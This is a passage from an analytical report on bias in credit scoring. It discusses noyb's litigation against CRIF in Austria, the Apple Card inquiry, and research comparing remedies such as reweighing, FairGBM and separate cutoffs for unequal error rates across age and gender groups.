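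noyb planned a broader test. In its 2025 appeal for volunteers, noyb's *CRIF has a 'score' for almost everyone in Austria*, it proposed to compare people's scores with their actual incomes, with help from a university. By January 2026 the evaluation was almost complete, according to noyb's *CRIF case shows* (2026), which expected further results within weeks. In June, Schrems said there was no significant correlation between the scores and people's finances in the cases examined, as Dax (2026), in *Kreditauskunftsfirma vor Gericht*, reports. There appears to be no published study with the figures behind this statement.

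If the comparison included all 2,440 volunteers, even a correlation of about 0.04 would normally be statistically significant. A result below that would mean the scores contained almost no information about people's finances. The full figures are important because this would be somewhat surprising. The scores rise with age, and so do many people's incomes, at least during their working lives.

Even a careful comparison of scores with income could not measure wrong refusals or missed defaults, because some people with high incomes pay late and many with low incomes pay on time. CRIF says its score estimates the probability that a payment will fail, not a person's financial standing.

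A direct test would check calibration by comparing scores issued before a purchase with records of who later failed to pay. If women defaulted less often than men with the same score, the score would still overstate their risk relative to men's, even though women score higher on average. If they defaulted more often, the score would be giving too much weight to women's better average payment record. The same test could check whether the extra points for older people match their risk. CRIF's clients have the repayment records for such a test, at least for the customers they accepted.

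The Chamber of Labor, which represents employees in Austria, wants credit bureaus to assess people using only their own payment problems, such as debt-collection claims and insolvencies. This would stop bureaus from lowering people's scores because of their gender, age or address. But bureaus could no longer tell apart the roughly 90% of people with no such entries, and a lender that wanted to do so would need other information, such as their income.

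### The Austrian court cases

On June 9, 2026, noyb filed for an injunction to stop the credit bureau CRIF from scoring people about whom it has no payment data, Dax reports. The group also plans a class action and expects damages of about €500 per person. Its case relies on data protection law, not rules against age or gender discrimination.

A few months later, Austria's Supreme Court ruled in cases that a Viennese lawyer had brought independently. According to noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026), the court barred credit bureaus from collecting data that address publishers hold for marketing. Most of CRIF's address data comes from such publishers. Francisco says CRIF uses this data only to identify people, not to calculate their scores.

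heise online's *Bonitätsscoring ohne Anhaltspunkte* (2026) presents the outcome as a victory for CRIF's business model. On its reading, bureaus may still score people without any information about how they pay, and the court objected only to the trade in addresses. The two accounts are largely compatible, because a bureau could have a lawful scoring method and still obtain its data unlawfully. Neither account suggests that the court examined whether the scores were accurate.

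On June 11, 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court decided that the general statistics a bureau feeds into a credit score are not personal data on their own, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. The court overturned an order requiring a bureau to disclose those statistics to a man it had scored. The ruling may make such scores harder for outsiders to check, because people may be able to obtain their own scores without learning which group default rates the bureau used.

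The number of official complaints is a poor guide to the number of errors. Austria's social affairs ministry told parliament in September 2025 that it received only very occasional complaints about credit databases (Sozialministerium, 2025). But few people who are refused a contract because of a credit score know that the score was the cause, according to News.at. Those who don't know have little reason to complain about a credit bureau.

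### Klarna's figures on women and men

Klarna has also claimed that its female customers were less likely to default than its male customers, according to *BNPL*, an undated Retail Systems article about the British market. In the company's figures, women spent an average of £76 per order and men £98, and 23% of women paid more than nine days early, compared with 19% of men.

The company made this claim itself while facing criticism over young customers' debts, and the article gives no default rates. The figures on early payment can't replace them, because a customer who pays on the due date hasn't defaulted, and a difference between women and men among the earliest payers doesn't show how many of each never pay.

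Even if women default less often, this could be because their orders are smaller. A group-blind model that accounts for order size might then predict their risk correctly.

### The Apple Card inquiry

In 2019, Apple Card customers accused Goldman Sachs of discriminating against women, even though the law barred the bank from considering gender. Apple had launched the card that August with Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions. On November 7, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. An Apple co-founder then reported a large difference between his terms and his wife's. Within days, Goldman Sachs reviewed the files and raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

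For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed applicants who had complained, and asked the bank to explain its decisions about them. In every case the bank cited lawful factors, such as the applicant's credit score, income, debts or missed payments.

The department also used regression analysis to estimate how much results differed between women and men whose other recorded characteristics were the same. The data covered nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who had applied between the card's launch and the first complaints. The department concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination or disparate impact, but criticized the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

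The inquiry also found that spouses who shared their money often had different credit records. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. In others, one had several credit cards and a line of credit, while the other had a single card. Because the Apple Card did not allow authorized users, each spouse who wanted a card had to apply separately.

The inquiry is much stronger evidence about unequal treatment than the tweets. A few couples who notice a large difference cannot represent all applicants, and a difference between two spouses could have many causes. But the published report gives no approval rates or average credit limits for women and men, and it does not explain how the department determined applicants' gender, which American card issuers generally may not ask about. The entrepreneur's application was probably not in the data, because he lived in a state where spouses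 share ownership of most property acquired during marriage, and New York is not one of those states.

The method could not have found an accuracy gap. In the earlier example of an omitted attribute, a group-blind model predicts a risk of 8% for women whose true risk is 6% and for men whose true risk is 10%. A bank using that model might give them all a $4,000 limit, when it would have given the women $5,000 and the men $3,000 if it had known their true risks. A regression would show that women and men with equivalent records had identical limits. Any model that ignores gender and applies the same formula to everyone will tend to pass this test, as long as the regression accounts for all the facts the model uses.

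The department would have needed repayment data to find the error, and its report does not mention any. When the complaints began, the oldest accounts had been open for about three months, which is too short a time for many defaults. When the report came out in March 2021, they had been open for more than a year and a half.

The couples' mortgages show how an accuracy gap could arise. A woman might help repay a mortgage for ten years without her name on it. Her credit file would contain less evidence of her reliability than her husband's, so a lender might underestimate her. A regression that compares her only with men who have similarly short files does not test whether those files understate women's ability to repay. The department cautioned that its findings did not disprove unequal access to credit, and that credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination even when lenders use them lawfully.

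For a few months, Goldman Sachs tried using other data to assess applicants with limited or no credit history. People it would otherwise have refused could let the bank see which Apple devices they had bought and what payment methods they had on file with Apple. Those it approved got a credit limit of at most $2,500. The bank ended the program after concluding that the extra data did not make its credit decisions more accurate.

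## Experiments with remedies

A lender that finds an accuracy gap can change the training data, the way the model learns, or how it uses the model's scores to make decisions. Researchers have tested all three approaches on past loans and account applications. Most tests compare age groups, and a few compare women and men. Some remedies require each new applicant's age or gender, while others need this information only to train or test the model.

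### Changing the training data

Reweighing gives some past borrowers more influence on the model than others, so that group and repayment are unrelated in the training data. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 160 of the 200 younger people would repay. At the overall repayment rate of 88%, 176 would, so each of the 160 gets a weight of 176/160, or 1.1. Each of the 40 younger defaulters gets a weight of 0.6. Older people who repay get 0.98, and older defaulters get 1.2. In the weighted data, both groups default at a rate of 12%.

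A model trained on the reweighted data will accept more young people. But 20% of young people do default, so if the model can tell young from old, it will understate young people's risk. Reweighing therefore targets the approval gap. It can reduce wrong refusals among the young, but the lender will also miss more of their defaults. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann found in *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) that reweighing made the treatment of age groups much more even on seven credit datasets but also cut profits. The lender needs past borrowers' ages to calculate the weights but does not need a new applicant's age.

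Better data on people with thin files can reduce errors without this side effect. In the earlier example of noisy files, creditworthiness had a variance of 400 and a thin file had an error variance of 600, which made its reliability 0.4. Suppose the lender also obtains bank transactions, which give a second, independent signal with an error variance of 200. The best combination of the two has an error variance of

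$$\frac{1}{1/600 + 1/200} = 150$$

and a reliability of 400/550, or 0.73. Among thin-file applicants whose true creditworthiness is 30 points above average, the lender would then refuse 22% instead of 62%. The rate for equally good applicants with long files would stay at 13%.

Results with real data are less predictable. Adding bank transactions and device data nearly removed the age and gender differences in the Spanish microloans, but Goldman Sachs stopped using its extra data because they did not improve its decisions. The lender pays for the additional data, and applicants give up some privacy. The lender needs applicants' age and gender only to check whether the gap has narrowed.

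### Penalizing unequal errors during training

*FairGBM* changes how a gradient-boosted model learns. Besides correcting earlier errors, each new tree must keep down a penalty for unequal wrong refusal rates, so it tries to reduce

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{gap}$$

The number *λ* determines how heavily the algorithm penalizes the gap. It starts at zero. After each tree, the algorithm raises *λ* if the gap is larger than allowed, so the penalty grows until the trees start to close the gap.

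A count of wrong refusals is difficult to train on because it changes in jumps. If the cutoff is 50% and an honest applicant's predicted fraud risk falls from 60% to 55%, the model still refuses the applicant, so the count doesn't register the improvement. FairGBM therefore builds its trees using a smooth substitute, in which an honest applicant with predicted risk *p* adds −ln(1 − *p*) to the group's score. That is 0.05 for a risk of 5%, 0.69 for 50% and 2.3 for 90%. The algorithm still uses the actual count to adjust *λ*, so the adjustment reflects any remaining gap in wrong refusals, even if the substitute misses it.

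A second penalty applies when wrong refusals exceed 5% of all honest applicants. Without it, the model would learn to treat groups equally at a cutoff of 50%, which is far too high for detecting fraud, and the gap could return when the bank chose a lower cutoff.

The researchers tested FairGBM on the European bank's account applications. They trained 100 versions of it and 100 of LightGBM, the ordinary model it is based on, using six months of data. They used the seventh month to choose among the versions and the eighth to test them. They based this choice on a weighted average of the share of fraud caught and the ratio between the wrong refusal rates of people under 50 and people aged 50 or over. A ratio of 1 means equal rates.

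| Weight on catching fraud | LightGBM: ratio | LightGBM: fraud caught | FairGBM: ratio | FairGBM: fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.78 | 55.8% | 0.90 | 64.7% |
| 75% | 0.67 | 61.1% | 0.88 | 65.9% |
| 95% | 0.36 | 67.3% | 0.80 | 66.6% |

With 95% of the weight on catching fraud, FairGBM more than doubled the ratio and caught 0.7 percentage points less fraud, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If 23% of honest applicants were 50 or over, as in the base synthetic dataset, and both models wrongly refused the full 5% of honest applicants allowed, FairGBM would lower the wrong refusal rate from about 10% to 6% for older applicants and raise it from 3.5% to 4.7% for younger ones.

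A competing method that tried out a range of fixed penalties reached a ratio of 0.98, but it caught only 24% of fraud.

FairGBM took 2.4 times as long to train as LightGBM. It needs applicants' age groups during training but not when it makes decisions. Its mathematical guarantees apply only to a version that uses a random number of trees for each applicant, which could give two identical applicants different answers. In practice, using all the trees gave similar results. The evidence on age comes from one bank and one test month, so it does not show how long the improvement would last if fraudsters changed their methods.

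### Choosing among similarly accurate models

The LightGBM columns above show that a bank can narrow the gap just by choosing a different version of an ordinary model. Before training, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the number of trees and their depth. They normally try many combinations and keep the one that predicts best. For *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues trained five types of model with 10,000 combinations of settings on the bank's applications. Models that caught about the same amount of fraud differed widely in how evenly they treated age groups.

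They therefore proposed scoring each model on both goals:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \times \text{accuracy} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{fairness}$$

Here accuracy is the share of fraud caught, fairness is the ratio of wrong refusal rates, and *α* is the weight on accuracy. To save computing time, the preferred search first trains many models briefly, for example 81. It keeps the best third, trains those for longer, and repeats this until one remains. Another version adjusts *α* during the search, giving fairness more weight if the models found so far are accurate but unfair.

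Compared with a search for accuracy alone, this approach increased fairness by 111% but caught 6% less fraud. An increase of that size would raise a ratio of 0.33 to 0.70. The search took no extra training time. The bank needs applicants' ages to compare the models, but not to train them or to make decisions. The bank bears the cost of the additional missed fraud, and some honest younger applicants may be refused who would otherwise have been accepted if the overall rate of wrong refusals stays the same.

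This remedy works only if one of the trained models is fairer. In the *FairGBM* test, choosing among 100 LightGBM models raised the ratio from 0.36 to 0.67 but lowered the share of fraud caught from 67.3% to 61.1%. FairGBM did better on both measures because it searched for fairer models during training.

### Separate cutoffs

A lender can also keep its model and apply a different cutoff to each group. In the example of 1,000 applicants, the model wrongly refuses 20% of reliable younger people and 10% of reliable older people. Suppose that 16 of the 24 refused younger people with the lowest predicted risks would repay and 8 would not. If the lender raises the cutoff for younger people just enough to accept these 24, the two groups' wrong refusal rates become equal.

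| | One cutoff | Higher cutoff for younger people |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals, younger | 32 of 160 (20%) | 16 of 160 (10%) |
| Wrong refusals, older | 72 of 720 (10%) | 72 of 720 (10%) |
| Missed defaults, younger | 12 of 40 (30%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Missed defaults, older | 20 of 80 (25%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Profit, if a default costs as much as four repaid loans earn | 648 | 632 |

Older applicants lose nothing. The lender's profit, measured in the table in units of one repaid loan, falls by about 2.5%. Sixteen younger people get a loan they can repay, and eight get one they cannot, which may harm them more than a refusal would have. The gap in missed defaults also grows from 5 to 25 points. The lender would profit from the change only if a default cost it less than it earns from two repaid loans.

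In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) tested this remedy on American credit files. They compared people by neighborhood income, not by age or gender. A neighborhood counted as lower-income if its median income was below 80% of the median for its metropolitan area, or for its state if it was outside a metropolitan area. The data included each person's year of birth, so a similar test by age would be possible.

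The researchers trained models to predict whether people who were not already in default would fall at least 90 days behind on any debt within two years. They then simulated a lender that accepts everyone above a single credit-score cutoff. In the most recent training data, the lender accepted 85% of reliable people from lower-income areas and 91% of those from other areas. The researchers lowered the cutoff for lower-income areas until these rates were equal and kept the original cutoff for other areas. They then applied both cutoffs to data from later years, which had not been used to train the models.

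Closing the gap reduced profit by about 0.6%, assuming that a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns. A gradient-boosted model with separate cutoffs still earned more than a simpler model with one cutoff for everyone. A lender that switched from the simpler model to the gradient-boosted one could therefore introduce separate cutoffs and still increase its profit, although it would earn slightly more by keeping a single cutoff.

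The paper's figures on borrowers are harder to interpret. With separate cutoffs, the share of all people in lower-income areas who were accepted and repaid rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, while the share who were accepted and defaulted rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. Closing a gap of 6 or 7 points among reliable people could not raise the first share by 9.6 points. The additional loans would also have increased profit at four to one, since 9.6 is more than four times 1.8. Both shares clearly rose, but the number of extra defaults per additional good loan is uncertain.

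A lender that uses separate cutoffs must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and American law forbids it to use gender in this way. Guessing the group from first names would weaken the remedy. In the earlier example, a lender wrongly refuses 15% of women and 5% of men, and a tool mislabels 200 of 1,000 reliable women as men. If the lender relaxes the cutoff for people labeled female until it wrongly refuses only 5% of the women in that group, it still wrongly refuses 15% of the 200 mislabeled women, and the rate for all women is 7%. The relaxed cutoff also helps men mislabeled as women, so the men's rate falls below 5%. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026), which studies default predictions for different income groups, cites a 2020 result by Pranjal Awasthi and others that adjustments to equalize error rates degrade rapidly when group labels are unreliable.

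### Eight methods on seven credit datasets

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann compared eight remedies, dividing younger from older applicants at age 25. Their main fairness measure is the average odds difference, which Kim and colleagues also used, but without its sign. It shows how much stricter a model is with one age group than with the other when comparing people with the same repayment outcome.

The last two columns of the table give results for Home Credit, the largest dataset, with 307,511 loans. Profit in those columns is in euros per €100 lent, after subtracting the interest the lender lost by wrongly refusing loans.

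| Remedy | Stage | Average change in strictness gap | Average change in profit | Home Credit: gap in points | Home Credit: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 24.4 | 3.67 |
| Reweighing | Before training | −61% | −23% | 9.6 | 3.53 |
| Disparate impact remover | Before training | −5% | −11% | 20.1 | 3.61 |
| Prejudice remover | During training | −9% | −4% | 13.6 | 3.72 |
| Adversarial debiasing | During training | −3% | −14% | 24.6 | 3.71 |
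| Meta fair algorithm | During training | +21% | −7% | 26.6 | 3.67 |
| Reject option | After training | −75% | −31% | 2.1 | 3.50 |
| Equalized-odds cutoffs | After training | +11% | −60% | 24.8 | 2.60 |
| Platt scaling | After training | +108% | −27% | 36.4 | 3.71 |

The reject option narrowed the gap most. It changes only the model's lowest-confidence decisions, accepting younger applicants and refusing older ones. All the Home Credit models accepted about 56% of applicants. If younger people had the lower approval rate both before and after, the published averages imply that the reject option raised their rate from about 24% to 51%, while the rate for older people fell from 57% to 56%. Only 4% of applicants were under 25, so a large change in their approval rate had little effect on everyone else's.

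The prejudice remover, which penalizes a model for predictions that depend on age group, had the lowest average cost. It even earned more than the average ordinary model on five of the seven datasets, but it clearly narrowed the gap on only three. Adversarial debiasing achieved little on average. It trains a second model to guess each person's age group from the first model's predictions, and penalizes the first model when the guesses are good.

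Recalibrating the scores separately for each age group with Platt scaling made the gap much wider. This is consistent with the conflict between calibration and equal error rates that arises when groups default at different rates.

Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that a lender can reduce unfairness to a reasonable level at a relatively low cost. By choosing the best combination of remedy and model for each dataset, a lender could bring the gap below 20 points for about 5% of its profit. Eliminating it would cost over 35%. But 20 points is a lenient standard, and the average ordinary model already met it on three of the seven datasets. The researchers also picked the best combinations using the test data, whereas a lender would have to choose before seeing the results.

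The cost also depends on the assumptions about profit, which are that a repaid loan earns 26.6% of the amount lent and a default loses 27.5% on average. Any remedy that adds missed defaults would probably cost more for a lender that loses as much on one default as it earns on four repaid loans.

The average odds difference can also miss an accuracy gap, as it does in the 1,000-applicant example. A remedy could therefore score well on this measure while the model still produced more false positives and more false negatives for young applicants.

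### Adjusting the facts behind a gender gap

In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) look for the recorded facts that cause a gap. They first test whether the difference between women and men is larger than chance would explain. If it is, they give every applicant the same value for one fact, such as the purpose of the loan, then rerun the unchanged model and repeat the test. A fact is a candidate for adjustment if fixing its value makes the difference statistically insignificant. Of the adjustments that pass the test, the lender chooses the one that loses the least accuracy or money.

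They applied this to German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loans, 310 of them to women. Most of the models they trained without gender passed the test. But when they slightly changed the range of settings for one model, a decision tree, the new version failed on almost every measure of fairness. Six facts about borrowers could be used to correct it, including their credit history, their savings and whether they had a telephone.

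When everyone was recorded as having no telephone, the approval gap was no longer statistically significant. The probability of seeing such a large gap by chance rose from 2% to 52%, while the AUC fell only from 0.839 to 0.833. Removing a fact and retraining the model worked less well. Without the borrower's account status, the AUC dropped to 0.673. Without credit history, the approval gap remained significant, perhaps because the new model relied on other facts related to gender.

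A gap can be large without being statistically significant. German Credit contains 201 women and 499 men who repaid. If around 10% of them are wrongly refused, the gap between women and men has to reach about 5 percentage points to be significant. A model that wrongly refused 14% of the women who repaid and 10% of the men would usually show no significant gap.

The researchers also trained and tested these models on the same 1,000 loans. Their second dataset covered credit card customers in Taiwan and had separate test data. Two of the six models had a significant approval gap between women and men on this dataset. Giving everyone the same value for a previous payment corrected the gap in one model and lowered its AUC from 0.770 to 0.767. With 8,575 people in the test data, the method could detect gaps of about 1.5 points in wrong refusals. But the researchers appear to have chosen the adjustment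 using those same people, so it would need testing on new customers.

The lender needs gender only to run the tests. Much of the burden falls on people whose recorded information had helped them, such as borrowers with a telephone if the model counted that in their favor. Across the adjustments to the German model, the lender's cost of errors rose by 11.5% to 14.5% on average, but giving every loan the same purpose reduced it by 9%.

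### Training without group labels

A lender that has never recorded age or gender can have an algorithm find groups in the other data it holds about people. In *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025) train one model to sort people into groups and, at the same time, a separate prediction model for each group. They aim to make each group's model at least as accurate for its members as both a single model for everyone and any other group's model. If people could choose among the models, most members of each group would then have no reason to switch.

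With two learned groups, this method was correct for 74.2% of people in the German Credit test data. A single model was correct for 70.7%, and separate models for women and men were correct for 65.9%. Accepting every applicant would have been correct about 70% of the time, so the gain is modest. The researchers reported the settings that gave the best fairness result on each dataset, which may make their method look better than it is.

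The theory depends on assumptions that may not hold for a small lender. The method can match separate models for women and men if the recorded facts indicate gender and the sorting model can learn the connection. Each learned group must also be large. The paper gives a formula for how closely the fairness score in the training data matches the true score. With two groups, ensuring that the scores differ by no more than 0.1 with 95% confidence requires about 2,470 people in each group, but the German Credit dataset has 1,000 people in total.

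More importantly, the learned groups may not correspond to age or gender. The method could improve accuracy for both learned groups and still refuse more women who would have repaid. Its accuracy measure also gives equal weight to a wrong refusal and a missed default. Cai and colleagues did not report error rates for women and men, so the experiment does not show whether the method narrows a gender gap or whose error rates would rise. A lender could train and use these models without any demographic data, but it would need some to check for these effects.

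### The limits of small public datasets

Small datasets can show that a problem is possible. For example, the decision tree on German Credit shows that a routine change of settings can make a model fail a fairness test it had passed. Small datasets are much less useful for measuring how large a gap is or determining which remedy narrows it most.

Some public datasets contain far more young people than the South German data, where a test sample includes only a few dozen. The car loan dataset in *findr* has 233,154 loans, 23% of them to people aged 25 or under. A 20% test sample would contain more than 8,000 young people who repaid, enough to measure a wrong refusal rate of 10% to within about 0.6 percentage points.

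Researchers also reuse the same few datasets. Four of the works in this section test their methods on German Credit or a corrected version of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had used data from a different lender's customers.

### Whether equal errors mean worse decisions for everyone

A common objection to equalizing error rates is that a lender can do it by treating the better-served group worse. Tomar found cases of this in tests on census data. FairGBM could produce the same result, because its penalty shrinks whether the model refuses fewer honest people in the worse-treated group or more in the better-treated group.

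Holding wrong refusals at 5% overall prevents a remedy from narrowing the age gap by making everyone worse off. If the groups keep their sizes, the ratio between their rates can improve only if the higher rate falls. The total number of honest people refused stays the same, but some of the refusals shift from older to younger applicants. Whether this shift is fair is debatable.

Meursault and colleagues avoided levelling down differently, by leaving the cutoff for higher-income areas unchanged. Reliable people in lower-income areas gained, and nobody elsewhere lost a loan. The levelling-down objection applies more strongly to the equalized-odds cutoffs in Kozodoi and colleagues' comparison, which cut the average AUC by 16% and profit by 60% without narrowing the strictness gap. The published results give only the gap between age groups, not each group's error rates, so they do not show which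 age group received the worse decisions.

Lenders can guard against levelling down by setting a maximum for each group's error rates as well as for the gap between groups. But a lender that already makes the best possible use of its data may need new information about young people to stay within those limits.

### The data each remedy needs and who bears the cost

All the remedies require age or gender data for testing, for at least a sample of applicants. Some also require these data to build the model or make decisions. The table includes group-aware models, which, in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, corrected the overstatement of women's risk.

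| Remedy | Group data for training or adjustment | Group data for each decision | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data on thin files | No | No | The lender, and applicants who give up privacy |
| Reweighing | Yes | No | The lender, and people who get loans they cannot repay |
| FairGBM | Yes | No | Honest people in the group the model treated better |
| Choosing a fairer model | Only to compare models | No | The lender, through missed fraud or defaults |
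| Group-aware model | Yes | Yes | People whose risk the old model understated |
| Separate cutoffs | Yes | Yes | The lender, and people who get loans they cannot repay |
| Reject option | Yes | Yes | The lender, and borderline applicants in the other group |
| Fixing one recorded fact | Only to choose the fact and its value | No | People for whom that fact was an advantage |
| Learned groups | No | No | Unknown for women and men |
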